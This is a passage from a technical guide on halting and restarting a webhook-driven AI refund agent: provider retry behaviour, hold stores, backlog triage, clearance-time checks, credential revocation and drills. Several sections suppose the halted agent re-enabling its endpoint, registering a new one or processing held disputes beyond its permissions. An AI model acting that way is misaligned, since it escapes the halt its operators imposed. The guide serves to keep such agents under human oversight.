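Providers also disagree about 4xx errors. In the June 2026 version of the proposed standard for webhook delivery, Panke treats most 4xx errors as final and most 5xx errors as temporary. But according to their own guides, Stripe and Svix count any status outside 2xx as a failed delivery and retry it, although Panke's survey of ten systems, including these two, found them broadly consistent in not retrying after a 4xx. The operator therefore has to look up each provider's rule before the halt.

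### A 400 does not turn Stripe away

*Stripe Webhook Was Silently Failing for 5 Days*, a developer's account from May 2026, describes a receiver that kept refusing Stripe's events. The developer, edhiblemeer, runs subscription software for Japanese nightlife businesses. Over five days, 21 deliveries of `invoice.paid`, the event for a paid subscription invoice, failed. The server was running normally and answered a test request, but the database lacked a record for one customer, and the code returned a 400 whenever it couldn't find a record. Stripe treated each 400 as a failure and tried again.

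The developer noticed only when Stripe emailed a warning that it would stop sending events on 10 May, nine days after the first failure. The nine-day period in the 2021 email may therefore still apply. After adding the missing record, the developer successfully resent one event by hand. By this account, Stripe's automatic retries delivered the remaining 20 the next day.

The numbers aren't fully consistent. One customer's monthly renewal would not normally produce 21 events, the next day's log shows only two deliveries, and Stripe's three-day window for an event from 1 May should have ended by 4 May. Some of the 21 were probably repeated attempts or later events. Still, returning 400s for days did not cancel the work, which went ahead once the receiver could return a success code. If a refund agent's receiver returned a 400 all weekend, the same backlog would build up at Stripe as if the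 server had been switched off.

To prevent a repeat, edhiblemeer changed the code to log a warning and return a 200 when a record is missing. That makes sense for one faulty record in normal operation. During a halt, the same change would discard events unless the code saved them first.

### 410 Gone and requests to wait

Under the Standard Webhooks specification, a sender that receives a 410 "should disable the webhook endpoint, and stop sending it messages", as quoted in Tessl's *webhook-delivery-tester*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents.

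A provider may use the specification without following this rule. Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* lists OpenAI, Resend and Svix among the compatible implementations, but some companies may have adopted only part of the specification. Google, for example, refers to it for the security headers of its Gemini API webhooks, and retries failed requests for 24 hours. OpenAI's guide describes which responses count as failures and makes no exception for a 410.

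Several providers do act on the code. Besides Ironclad and Mailchimp, the recruitment software company Kula disables an endpoint that returns a 410, and its *Retry Policy* includes sample code for this. A reply to sgolux's question *What happens when a webhook callback is responded to with a 410* confirmed that Smartsheet, which makes project-planning software, disables the webhook too. Kit, an email-marketing company, stops retrying the event but describes no effect on later ones. Justt, which handles payment disputes for merchants, also makes no further attempt, according to its *Webhook Retry Mechanism*.

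Other providers ignore a 410 response. ProcessOut keeps delivering to an address that returns a 404 or 410 for as long as the endpoint exists, and asks customers to delete the endpoint instead. In *Auto-disable webhooks that receive HTTP 410 Gone* (2025), a user asked the customer-support company Zendesk to add automatic disabling, which suggests Zendesk lacked it then.

A 410 is therefore a poor way to pause an agent. The provider can respond to a single 410 by stopping all later events as well, or it can ignore the code and keep resending the events.

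A receiver can also ask for a delay by adding a Retry-After header to a 429 or 503. Under Panke's proposal, the sender should wait at least that long before its next attempt. Kit honours the header on both codes. Stripe's webhook guide doesn't mention the header, and ProcessOut treats a 429 as an ordinary failed attempt.

If the provider supports the Retry-After header, the shop could ask on Friday for a delay until Sunday at 18:00. But the provider would retry at that time even if the investigation was still going on. If every response gave the same time, the whole weekend's events could also arrive together. Retry-After is better suited to a short pause whose end the operator can predict.

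### Disabling or deleting the endpoint

Unlike switching off the server, disabling the endpoint in the provider's settings stops deliveries no matter which program answers at the address. If a colleague turns the server on to copy sales figures, events from Stripe won't restart the agent.

Disabling a Stripe endpoint ends an event's retries only if one falls due while the endpoint is disabled, so the endpoint has to stay disabled until every failed event has had a retry fall due. Suppose the shop switches off the server on Friday at 18:00, then disables the endpoint on Saturday from 18:00 to 19:00. By the time it disables the endpoint, 1,440 events have failed. If Stripe's waits start at one minute and double, only 303 of those events have a retry due in that hour. Stripe gives up on the 303 and keeps retrying the other 1,137.

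If the endpoint stays off for the full 48 hours, none of the earlier retries should still be pending, because the longest wait on that schedule is about 34 hours. The shop then has to fetch the weekend's events from Stripe's 30-day list, including those that Stripe never tried to deliver.

At other providers, changing an endpoint can empty its backlog immediately. According to *Webhook Endpoints* from Linq, a messaging company, Linq reports that it has dropped waiting events and returns a cursor marking the first one. A developer can use the cursor to fetch the events later, as long as Linq still has them. The operator should save that response, because a webhook doesn't include its position in the stream, and reconnecting without the cursor skips the dropped events.

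A few deliveries may still arrive after the operator changes the endpoint, so the operator should stop the worker first. Agile Telecom's *Revoke delivery-status webhook* warns that requests the text-message company has already sent can reach the old address after the customer deletes the webhook.

Deleting a webhook is harder to reverse than deactivating it. GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* states that users can reactivate a deactivated webhook but cannot restore a deleted one. At SpherePay, a payments company, deletion also invalidates the signing secret, so the receiver must be reconfigured with the replacement endpoint's new secret. For a halt that should end on Sunday, deletion adds work with little benefit.

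The operator may not have permission to delete the endpoint. According to Kit's *Delete a webhook endpoint*, only the app that created an endpoint can delete it, and a request with an ordinary API key fails. If the halted agent belongs to the app that created the endpoint, revoking the app's access first could leave the operator unable to delete it. Kit recommends disabling the endpoint for a temporary stop.

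After an operator changes the endpoint's address, Shopify still sends retries of earlier events to the old one. To intercept those retries, the operator has to replace the program at the old address.

### Events that change what Stripe does next

For some events, Stripe's next step depends on the receiver's answer. One is `invoice.created`, which Stripe sends after drafting an invoice. According to Stripe's *Using webhooks with subscriptions*, Stripe normally finalises invoices with automatic collection by itself and can't collect payment until it does. If it gets no successful answer to `invoice.created`, it waits for up to 72 hours and then finalises the invoice anyway, so refusing the event delays billing but doesn't stop it. For example, if a subscription renews on Friday at 20:00 and the receiver never answers, the invoice could stay a draft until Monday at 20:00.

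Stripe's *Status transitions and finalization* requires a successful answer from "all listening webhooks", so one failing receiver can delay invoices even if the shop's accounting software answers correctly. The rule also covers the endpoints of outside platforms connected to the shop's Stripe account. It doesn't apply to invoices with a custom finalisation time, or to payments that Stripe attempts immediately, such as the first payment for a new subscription.

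Acknowledging the event also lets billing proceed, because Stripe attempts payment an hour after all the listening endpoints have answered successfully. Suppose the halted system normally adds the month's extra charges to each draft invoice. If a hold store accepts the event on Friday at 20:00, Stripe may charge the customer at about 21:00 without them. The shop couldn't add them to that invoice on Sunday, because Stripe allows edits only while an invoice is a draft. A shop that wants to stop billing should pause payment collection or set a longer grace period at Stripe.

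The refund agent doesn't need `invoice.created`. Stripe allows up to 16 event destinations per account, so the shop can handle billing at a separate endpoint and remove invoice events from the agent's. The phrase "all listening webhooks" suggests a failure at the agent's endpoint would then no longer delay invoices.

Other events need an answer within moments. A company that issues payment cards through Stripe can receive `issuing_authorization.request`, a request to approve or decline a purchase while the cardholder is still paying, so an answer on Sunday would be useless. If an agent normally makes that decision, a small separate program should answer during the halt by a fixed rule, such as declining everything above a set amount. Stripe's payment pages can also wait for the receiver to answer the completed-checkout event before sending the customer to the next page.

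### Should the shop discard events?

Accepting an event and then discarding it gives strong protection against unwanted work, because the provider stops retrying it and the company keeps no copy that a forgotten worker could process. It may also protect against a mistaken replay later. Bird's *How are failed webhooks retried* explains that the messaging company's replay function skips events the endpoint has already accepted, so a colleague who replayed the whole weekend would not bring the discarded events back. Resend is less safe here because users can also replay successful deliveries.

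This suits events that lose their value quickly. For example, if an agent adds capacity when server load is high, Friday night's load alerts are no longer needed on Sunday.

The refund agent's events involve money that customers may be owed. The shop still owes a refund to someone who returned a faulty product on Saturday, even though it has halted the agent. Disputes also have deadlines for submitting evidence, and a shop that misses the deadline will normally lose the money even if the claim was false. Stripe warns that if an application doesn't receive dispute events, disputes go unnoticed until someone checks the Dashboard. Discarding the events has the same effect, and Stripe sends no failure warning because it counts every delivery as successful.

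The shop could recover the discarded events from Stripe's 30-day list, but someone has to remember to do it. At a provider like Bird, the rule that prevents accidental replays also makes recovery harder. The operator should discard only types of event that the company has chosen in advance, which should not include disputes or refund requests. The operator should also log the ID of each discarded event.

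### Keeping the events in a hold store

A hold store lets the shop accept events without acting on them. A small program replaces the usual receiver at the same address and handles each delivery as follows:

1. It checks the signature and timestamp.
2. It saves the original body, the headers, the event's ID and the time of arrival in a store that no worker reads.
3. It returns a 2xx once the event is in the store. If saving fails, it returns a 500, and Stripe tries again later.

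According to Cerebrum's *Response Requirements*, receivers should return a 2xx only after they have safely stored the notification. If the program answered first and crashed before storing the event, Stripe would stop retrying it even though the shop didn't have it.

The program should check the signature on arrival, because a request saved on Friday will fail the five-minute timestamp check by Sunday. The timestamp check also gives some protection against accidents, since a properly written receiver will reject the saved requests if someone resends them unchanged.

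Duplicates will arrive, so the store should accept each event ID only once. Tessl recommends saving the ID and checking for a duplicate in a single database operation, because two copies that arrive together could otherwise both pass the check. The program must keep the hold store's IDs separate from the agent's log of processed events. Otherwise, the agent would later skip every held event as a duplicate.

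A hold store is particularly useful when nobody knows how long the halt will last. In the earlier 96-hour example, Stripe stopped retrying 1,440 of the 5,760 events before the halt ended, while a hold store would have kept them all. Staff can also read new disputes during the halt and handle urgent ones by hand. Because the deliveries succeed, Stripe sends no warning emails that might prompt a colleague to try to repair the endpoint.

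The main drawback is that the shop has to write and test the program before it needs it, since a mistake made in a hurry on Friday evening could lose real events. The store will also contain customers' names and complaints, so the shop has to restrict access to it and decide when to delete the contents. Stripe's list will show no backlog, and someone has to sort through what may be 2,880 events before the restart.

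A hold store works only if no worker can read it. A normal internal queue with its worker switched off does not qualify, because the next worker to start will empty it. A cloud folder that automatically starts a program when a new file arrives does not qualify either. A paused relay connection qualifies only if no colleague or script can resume it without approval.

An AI agent needs stricter limits than ordinary code because it chooses its own steps. Ordinary code reads only the queue its developer specified. An agent with broad database access might look for unfinished disputes, find the hold store and start working on the disputes in it. The shop should put the hold store in a separate database that the agent has no login for. The receiving program needs permission to add events but not to read them back.

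### Who may turn the endpoint back on

The person who authorises the restart should also control the endpoint, with a named deputy for when they are unavailable. The same two people should control which program answers at the address, because replacing the hold program with the old receiver would end the halt even if nothing changed at Stripe. Other developers can keep permission to view deliveries, which they may need to find the fault.

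Providers often make it easy to re-enable a webhook. Kula requires one API request with a valid token. Ironclad lets a user re-enable it through the API or the settings page, and the webhook starts receiving events immediately. Smartsheet requires the receiver to pass verification again, but that mainly shows that the receiver works. None of these steps involves checking whether the company has approved a restart.

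The halted agent's credentials should not allow any of this. The agent may well run during the halt, because a developer looking for the fault will probably want to reproduce it. If the developer asks why no disputes are arriving, an agent with permission to change the endpoint might reasonably decide to turn it back on, even without intending to evade the halt.

Some providers now offer tools for this work. Bird's *Webhooks & events* describes a setup procedure for AI agents that covers finding an existing endpoint, creating a new one and sending a test event. Agents can follow it using Bird's command-line tool or an MCP server, a standard way of giving agents access to outside tools. These tools are helpful in normal operation, but the operator should remove them from a halted agent.

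Disabling the old endpoint is not enough if the agent has a full Stripe secret key, because one API request with that key can register a new endpoint at any public HTTPS address, as Stripe's example shows. The agent should have a restricted key that allows refunds but not changes to webhooks. The operator should also revoke that restricted key during the halt.

### The choice for the refund agent

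For the shop, a hold store is the best option if the program is ready on Friday. The operator first revokes the refund key and stops the worker, then puts the hold program at the existing address. The endpoint stays enabled at Stripe, but without invoice events. A test event should appear in the store without starting an agent session. Each morning, a staff member reads the new disputes, handles any that can't wait and records the result next to the held event.

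Starting the hold program a little late does little harm. If it starts at 19:00 instead of 18:00, Stripe will have failed to deliver about 60 events. If Stripe waits one minute before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, all 60 would arrive by about 19:32.

If the shop has no hold program, it should disable the endpoint at Stripe until Sunday. The shop loses Stripe's automatic retries, but a receiver that comes online by accident can't receive the backlog, and staff can fetch the events when they are ready to review them. They should still check the Dashboard for urgent disputes over the weekend.

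The coding agent that receives events from GitHub needs a different fallback. If its operator deactivates the webhook, GitHub makes no deliveries and so probably has no failed ones to resend later. It is better to leave the webhook active, switch off the receiver and disable any redelivery script, because GitHub then keeps the failed deliveries available to resend for its usual three days.

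## Clearing the backlog and restarting

By Sunday afternoon, the shop's developers have fixed the fault in the refund agent. The weekend's 2,880 events are still waiting, at Stripe if the operator switched off the receiver, or in the hold store if the shop had one ready. Before starting the worker, staff list the events, decide what to do with each, and add a check that stops the worker from acting on any event they have not approved.

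### Listing the events

The worker stays off while staff make the list, because a running worker would act on events they were still deciding about.

If the receiver was off, the shop can request the missed events through Stripe's API. Stripe recommends three parameters:

- `delivery_success=false` returns events that are still pending, or that have used up their attempts, for at least one of the account's endpoints.
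- `types` names the event types the endpoint listens for. The limit is 20, according to Stripe's *List all events*.
- `ending_before` takes the ID of the last event that Stripe delivered before the outage, and limits the list to later ones.

Stripe returns 10 events per page by default and 100 at most, so fetching the full list takes at least 29 requests. Someone who fetches only the first page may mistake it for the whole backlog. Stripe's libraries can fetch the remaining pages automatically.

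After a halt, the list of events should start earlier than the last successful delivery, which is where Stripe suggests starting. Otherwise, it could omit an event from Thursday that was still failing when the operator stopped the receiver on Friday. Staff can use the `created` parameter, which takes a range of dates, to start the list three days before the halt and cover the whole retry window.

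The filter also misses events in the internal queue, because Stripe counts them as delivered. Staff have to add those from the queue itself. If a hold store accepted the weekend's events, the filtered list may be empty. Staff then work from the hold store and use Stripe's unfiltered list to check that nothing is missing. They also need the unfiltered list if the operator disabled the endpoint, since Stripe may never have tried to deliver the weekend's events.

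Stripe keeps retrying an event that staff have handled or resent by hand until an automatic attempt gets a 2xx response or the retry window closes. Before the receiver comes back online, staff therefore need to add the ID of each settled event to the record of handled events. When Stripe retries one of these events, the receiver should verify the signature, find the ID in the record, and return a 200 without passing the event to the worker.

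The record can also hide unfinished work. Stripe's sample code marks an event as "processing" before the work starts and "processed" afterwards, and skips any event with either mark so that two workers don't handle the same one. But if the operator stopped the agent halfway through a dispute, the event stays marked "processing". Every retry then gets a 200, and nobody finishes the dispute. Staff should look for events still marked "processing" and review each one by hand.

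### Sorting 2,880 events

Staff can start by grouping the events by payment, because one dispute often produces several events as the customer and the bank add information. If 1,900 of the 2,880 events on the list are followed by a later event for the same payment, the list covers 980 payments. A script fetches the current state of each payment from Stripe, which takes about a third as many requests as looking up every event.

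Suppose 500 of those payments need no further work because the customers either withdrew their disputes or heard nothing by Saturday, phoned the shop and got a refund from staff. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns that long backlogs lead systems to process requests the client has already given up on, and the refunded payments are an example. Staff have to check the shop's own records as well as Stripe's, since Stripe doesn't show refunds by bank transfer.

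The remaining 480 payments still need a decision. For 420 of them, the dispute is open, the shop's records agree with Stripe's, and the repaired agent can handle that kind of case. The other 60 go to a person.

| Group | Events | Typical case | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | 2,400 | A later event or a member of staff has already dealt with it | The ID, as handled |
| Still needed | 420 | An open dispute with consistent records | The ID, as approved |
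| Needs a human decision | 60 | A part-paid refund, a deadline on Monday, or a case like those the agent got wrong on Friday | Nothing until someone has settled the case, then the ID as handled |

The 60 cases take one person five hours at five minutes each, while the whole backlog would take 240 hours. The agent can handle 20 events an hour on top of its normal work, so it needs 21 hours for the approved events, while all 2,880 would take six days.

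A fixed script can pick out most of the superseded events, and a person can check a sample. The refund agent should not sort the events, because the shop halted it for making bad decisions about refunds.

Staff should approve individual event IDs instead of a period such as "all of Saturday". Approving a period would let through any Saturday event that was missing from the list and nobody has looked at. An approval can also go out of date, because the agent may not reach an event approved on Sunday afternoon until Monday. The worker should therefore fetch the payment's state again just before it acts.

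### Replaying events or reading the current state

Replaying means passing old events to the normal handler, usually in their original order. The alternative is to ask the provider for the current state of each payment or dispute and act on that.

Replay is right when every event counts separately. An accounting program that adds up payments needs all of them, because the latest payment does not include the earlier ones. An audit may also need the full sequence. Stripe's *Migrate from snapshot events to thin events* explains that fetching an object returns its latest state. A program that reads only the current state therefore can't tell that a dispute was open on Saturday morning and closed by the evening.

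Fetching an object's current state works better than replaying events when later events replace earlier ones, as with the status of a dispute. It also avoids two problems with replay. First, an event keeps the structure of the Stripe API version in effect when it was created, so if the developers moved to a new version while repairing the agent, the new handler may misread the weekend's events. Second, in rare cases Stripe fails to create an event, so it never appears in any list and can't be replayed. Stripe instead sends a notice, currently in public preview, that identifies the affected object so the shop can fetch it.

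The best method for the refund agent combines the two. Staff can use the old events to find which payments changed over the weekend, then check each payment's current state to decide what to do about it.

Once staff have read the current state of every open dispute, they don't need to replay earlier updates about those disputes. Similarly, according to the Amazon Builders' Library, a system that processes small changes quickly but also runs periodic full synchronisations can drop any queued message that arrived before the latest full synchronisation.

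Before replaying events, an operator also has to check which ones the provider's replay function includes. The messaging company Bird selects events by when a delivery attempt failed (*Replay failed deliveries*). A replay of everything since Sunday at 18:00 can therefore include a Saturday event whose latest retry failed on Sunday evening. Bird's replay also omits events that occurred while the endpoint was paused, because they have no failed attempt. Whop, a marketplace for digital products, can resend every delivery in a period, including successful ones, unless the user limits the replay to failures (*Replay Deliveries in a Range*).

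### Refunds that the halt interrupted

Suppose the agent sent Stripe a refund request at 17:59 on Friday, and the operator stopped the agent before Stripe's reply arrived. The agent's log does not show whether the customer got the money.

Normally the worker could safely repeat the request with the same idempotency key, because Stripe would recognise the key and return the first result. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, version 1 of the API, which includes refunds, keeps these keys for at least 24 hours and can then delete them. If the worker repeats the request on Sunday evening with a deleted key, Stripe may treat it as a new refund. Stripe therefore advises against retrying after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. Staff should look up the payment, and contact Stripe if they still cannot tell what happened.

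Within the first 24 hours, the key also partly protects against an agent that decides differently the second time. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe returns an error if the agent repeats a request with the same key but a different amount. The shop can't rely on that protection after a weekend halt.

Stripe also rejects a refund if the shop has already refunded the whole payment, according to Stripe's *Create a refund*. This stops a second full refund but not a second partial one, since Stripe allows partial refunds until they add up to the whole payment. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, from the website-building company Wix, gives the example of a merchant who means to refund one $25 item from a $100 order but sends the request twice and refunds $50. Wix lets the merchant's program include in the request the amount already refunded according to the merchant's records,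 and rejects the request if that amount is wrong.

The shop can add a similar check to its own code. Before each refund, the worker looks up in Stripe the amount already refunded and compares it with the shop's record. If they differ, the worker passes the case to a person. This is weaker than Wix's check because two workers could both read the amount before either issues a refund, so only one worker at a time should handle a given payment. Storing the event's ID in the refund's metadata (custom fields that Stripe keeps with each object) also helps staff trace a refund to the event that caused it.

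### A check before each action

Sorting covers only the events that staff have found. A forgotten store, or a colleague's replay next month, can still send the worker an event that nobody has reviewed. The worker therefore needs its own check before it acts:

```
record = read the halt record
if reading fails, or record.clearance_time is empty:
    put the event in the hold store and stop

if event.id is in handled_ids:
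    stop

if event.created > record.clearance_time
   or event.id is in approved_ids:
    add event.id to handled_ids
    act on the event
else:
    put the event in the hold store
```

The halt record is a single entry that every copy of the worker reads. Its clearance time is empty during a halt, which blocks everything. The person who authorises the restart fills it in only when authorising it, because if someone entered Sunday at 18:00 in advance and the investigation overran, the agent would start by itself. The worker also treats an unreadable record as a halt, so a database fault on Sunday evening delays refunds instead of releasing unapproved ones.

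As with the hold store, the worker has to look up the event's ID and add it in a single database operation. If the worker then crashes before finishing the event, the ID stays in the record without a result, and a person has to review the event, as with the "processing" mark.

For an AI agent, this check belongs in ordinary code outside the model, both in the program that starts agent sessions and in the tool that issues refunds. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker, because the agent might misread it or find a reason to ignore it. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the halt record or the list of approvals. A session can last many minutes, so the refund tool should reread the halt record before each payment in case the operator has halted the agent again.

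### Why the check uses the creation time

Stripe signs each attempt anew, so a dispute from Friday evening that arrives on Monday has a Monday timestamp in its header, which is after the clearance time. The `created` field in the body still shows Friday, and altering it would invalidate the signature.

Other providers use different names for the two times. *Event ordering*, from the money-transfer company Wise, distinguishes `occurred_at`, when the event happened, from `sent_at`, when Wise sent the notification. Two of Wise's event types have no field for the time of the event. Wise suggests roughly ordering these events by `sent_at`, but using `sent_at` in the clearance check would let old events through. The worker should hold these events unless it can find out when they happened some other way.

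The worker also cannot just accept first attempts and hold retries, because a first attempt can arrive late too. During GitHub's delay in June 2026, some events took more than an hour to arrive even though GitHub was not retrying them.

Stripe advises developers not to use `created` to order events or identify duplicates, because it records whole seconds and two events can have the same value. This matters little for the clearance check, which only compares an event's `created` time with the time of the clearance. An event from the same second as the clearance goes to the hold store, where a person can approve it.

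The creation time of an OpenAI event can be misleading. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* defines `created_at` in a "response.completed" event as the time when the model finished. Suppose an agent submits a long job at 17:30, the operator halts the agent at 18:00 and clears it at 19:00, and the model finishes at 19:10. The event passes the check although the agent started the work before the halt. For such jobs, the worker should use the submission time from the company's own records.

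### Why the clearance time is the boundary

If a developer treats the backlog as everything from before the halt and sets the boundary at Friday at 18:00, all 2,880 events will pass, since they occurred after that time. Nobody has approved them, because the shop had withdrawn the agent's permission to act when they occurred.

With the boundary set at 18:00 on Sunday, none of them passes without individual approval. The check also blocks any pre-halt events left in the internal queue or the forgotten Hookdeck connection. A customer who opens a dispute at 18:01 on Sunday gets normal service.

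If the shop later halts the agent again, someone empties the clearance time, and the next authorised restart sets a new one.

### How long to keep handled IDs

The clearance time doesn't protect against duplicates of events that the agent was allowed to handle. Suppose the agent refunds a customer on Tuesday, two days after the restart, and a developer resends the event three weeks later while testing. The event is newer than the clearance time, so only the record of handled IDs prevents a second refund. The same applies to the 420 approved events, because Stripe may still retry them after the agent has finished.

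The record must therefore last longer than any store can return an event. In the shop's worksheet, the longest period is six months, because Sidekiq can keep jobs in its dead set for that long. If the operator clears the dead set and nobody uses it again, the longest period is 30 days, because staff can list or resend events at Stripe for that long. The shop should then keep the record for 30 days plus a few more as a margin.

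Keeping the IDs for six months takes little storage. At 60 events an hour, the agent handles about 260,000 events in that time, and their IDs take up perhaps a few tens of megabytes.

The record works only if a repeated event keeps its original ID. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* states that a redelivery has the same `X-GitHub-Delivery` header value as the original, and Whop also keeps the original ID.

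The record also has to survive a restart. One of Stripe's code examples keeps the handled IDs in the program's memory, though Stripe notes in a comment that developers should use something more durable in production. A shop that copied the example unchanged would lose every ID when it switched off the server. The example also adds each ID before the event's handler runs. If the handler fails, Stripe tries again, but the code treats the retry as a duplicate and skips it.

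### Reopening gradually

The operator should reopen the system in stages, so that a mistake affects a few customers instead of hundreds:

| Stage | What runs | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The receiver, with the worker off | A test event is in the queue and no agent session has started |
| 2 | The worker, on new events only, with a person approving each refund | Staff agree with the agent's first 20 decisions |
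| 3 | The worker, on new events without approval | Events have waited only minutes for several hours |
| 4 | The worker, on the 420 approved events as well, at up to 20 an hour | The approved events are finished |

Before stage 2, the operator should clear Sidekiq's retry set, because a new refund key could let old jobs succeed.

A limit on events per hour does not limit the money at risk, since one wrong refund can be large. The shop could also cap the total value of refunds per hour and have the worker stop and wait for a person when the total reaches the cap.

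New and old events should be in separate queues, so that new disputes don't wait behind the backlog. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, some Amazon systems check each message's age as they take it from the queue and move old messages to a second queue. They work through the second queue only after catching up on new messages.

The most useful figure to watch is each event's age when the worker handles it, measured from the event's creation time. At 20:00 on Sunday, two hours after clearance, nothing in the queue for new events should be more than two hours old. If an event is older, the check has failed or someone has bypassed it, and the operator should stop the worker. The time a message entered the queue is a poor substitute because SQS resets it when someone returns the message from a dead-letter queue.

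The age of the approved events needs to be measured separately, because they can be up to two days old and would hide a problem with new events. Amazon does something similar in its service for connected devices. It measures the age of messages on their first delivery attempt separately from the age of those it is retrying, so that devices that are slow to collect their messages do not obscure a fault in the whole system.

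While clearing its October 2018 backlog, GitHub weighed a quick recovery against the extra load on its own systems and the risk of flooding partner companies with notifications. It kept its public status at "degraded" until the whole backlog was gone. Several of its recovery time estimates were wrong because it had based them only on how fast it was processing data. For the same reason, the shop should tell customers that old disputes may take a few days, even though the calculation gives 21 hours.

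### Setting aside events that can't succeed

Some old events refer to things that no longer exist, such as a deleted customer account or a pull request in a deleted repository. If the worker keeps retrying these events, they can block the events queued behind them.

On 5 October 2022, retries caused a severe backlog of webhook events at GitHub. According to GitHub's availability report for that month, automated accounts were rapidly creating and deleting many repositories, and each change produced webhook events. By the time GitHub's delivery worker tried to build many of the messages, the data it needed was gone from the database. The worker retried the failed attempts, which kept it too busy to process new events. GitHub Actions also relied on those webhooks, so users' jobs were badly delayed.

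GitHub disabled the automated accounts, and deliveries returned to normal 31 minutes after the incident began. GitHub then changed the worker so that it no longer retries an event when the data does not exist, and re-enabled the accounts without further trouble.

A weekend's backlog has more of these events than normal traffic, because customers and staff have had two days to delete things. If Stripe or the shop's database confirms that an object does not exist, the refund agent's worker should move the event to a separate list for human review and go on to the next one. If the lookup times out or returns a server error, the object may still exist, so the worker should try again later, up to a fixed number of times.

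The receiver should still acknowledge an event that the worker will set aside, or Stripe will keep retrying it.

### A drill

Fintoc's guide to recovering missed events includes a rehearsal in which the developer stops the endpoint, sends test events, restarts the endpoint and runs the recovery. Fintoc expects the application to end up in the same state as if it had received the events live. In a drill for a halted system, by contrast, the old events should arrive without triggering any action.

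Stripe's sandbox is good for frequent, short drills. A developer can create test events with the `stripe trigger` command and resend them by hand. But retries there end within a few hours, so a sandbox drill can't show what happens when Stripe redelivers an event after a day of inactivity. The shop needs a live drill for that, perhaps once a year.

The live drill uses a copy of the receiver and the worker with its own endpoint at Stripe, so the real agent can keep serving customers. Staff make the test payments with their own cards and put a marker such as `halt-drill` in the metadata. The copy ignores all unmarked payments, and the real agent ignores the marked ones. To make any failure obvious, the copy's worker has instructions to refund every marked payment. The drill then goes like this:

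1. Halt the copy in the same way as the real agent, and confirm that its clearance time is empty.
2. Over the next hour, make ten marked payments of €1 each.
3. After 36 hours, switch on the copy's receiver and worker, as an uninformed colleague might.
4. Wait until Stripe's list of deliveries shows no pending attempts for the ten payments. Then resend one of the events by hand and run the start-up job that fetches missed events.
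5. Enter a clearance time and resend another of the ten.
6. Make one more payment, marked as a control, which the worker should now refund.

The drill has to last this long because of the gaps between retries. On the doubling schedule assumed earlier, the longest gap runs from about 34 hours to about 68 hours after the payment. If staff switched the receiver on after an hour, every old event would arrive within about another hour, and the drill would not test the long gap. Staff should use the actual times in Stripe's list to decide when to take step 3.

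The shop passes only if none of the ten marked payments leads to an action. Staff should look for refunds in Stripe, emails in the mail service's log and agent sessions in the AI company's usage records. The agent's own log is not enough, because a forgotten second copy of the worker might write its log elsewhere. The control payment matters because a crashed worker would also take no action on the ten payments.

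For the coding agent, the marked events can be pull requests with the marker in the title. The tester requests redelivery shortly before GitHub's three-day limit. If the company has a redelivery script, the script should run during the drill to test whether the check still works when the script sends old events.

### Common failures and how they show

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The check uses the time of the attempt | The worker handles unapproved events that are older than the clearance time |
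| The boundary is the start of the halt | The agent starts on the weekend's events as soon as the worker is on |
| Someone entered the clearance time in advance | The agent starts at the planned time, although nobody has signed off |
| Staff settled events by hand but did not record the IDs | Stripe's list still shows them as pending, and customers get second refunds hours or days later |
| The record of handled IDs is in memory or comes from an old backup | Customers from before the halt get repeated emails or refunds |
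| Events kept their "processing" mark | Stripe shows them as delivered and there are no errors, but the disputes stay open |
| Staff used the filtered list after disabling the endpoint | The list is much shorter than the usual weekend's traffic |
| The worker retries events about deleted objects | The same IDs keep appearing in the error log while new events wait longer and longer |
| A redelivery script is still running | Old GitHub events arrive in batches at regular times, such as every six hours |
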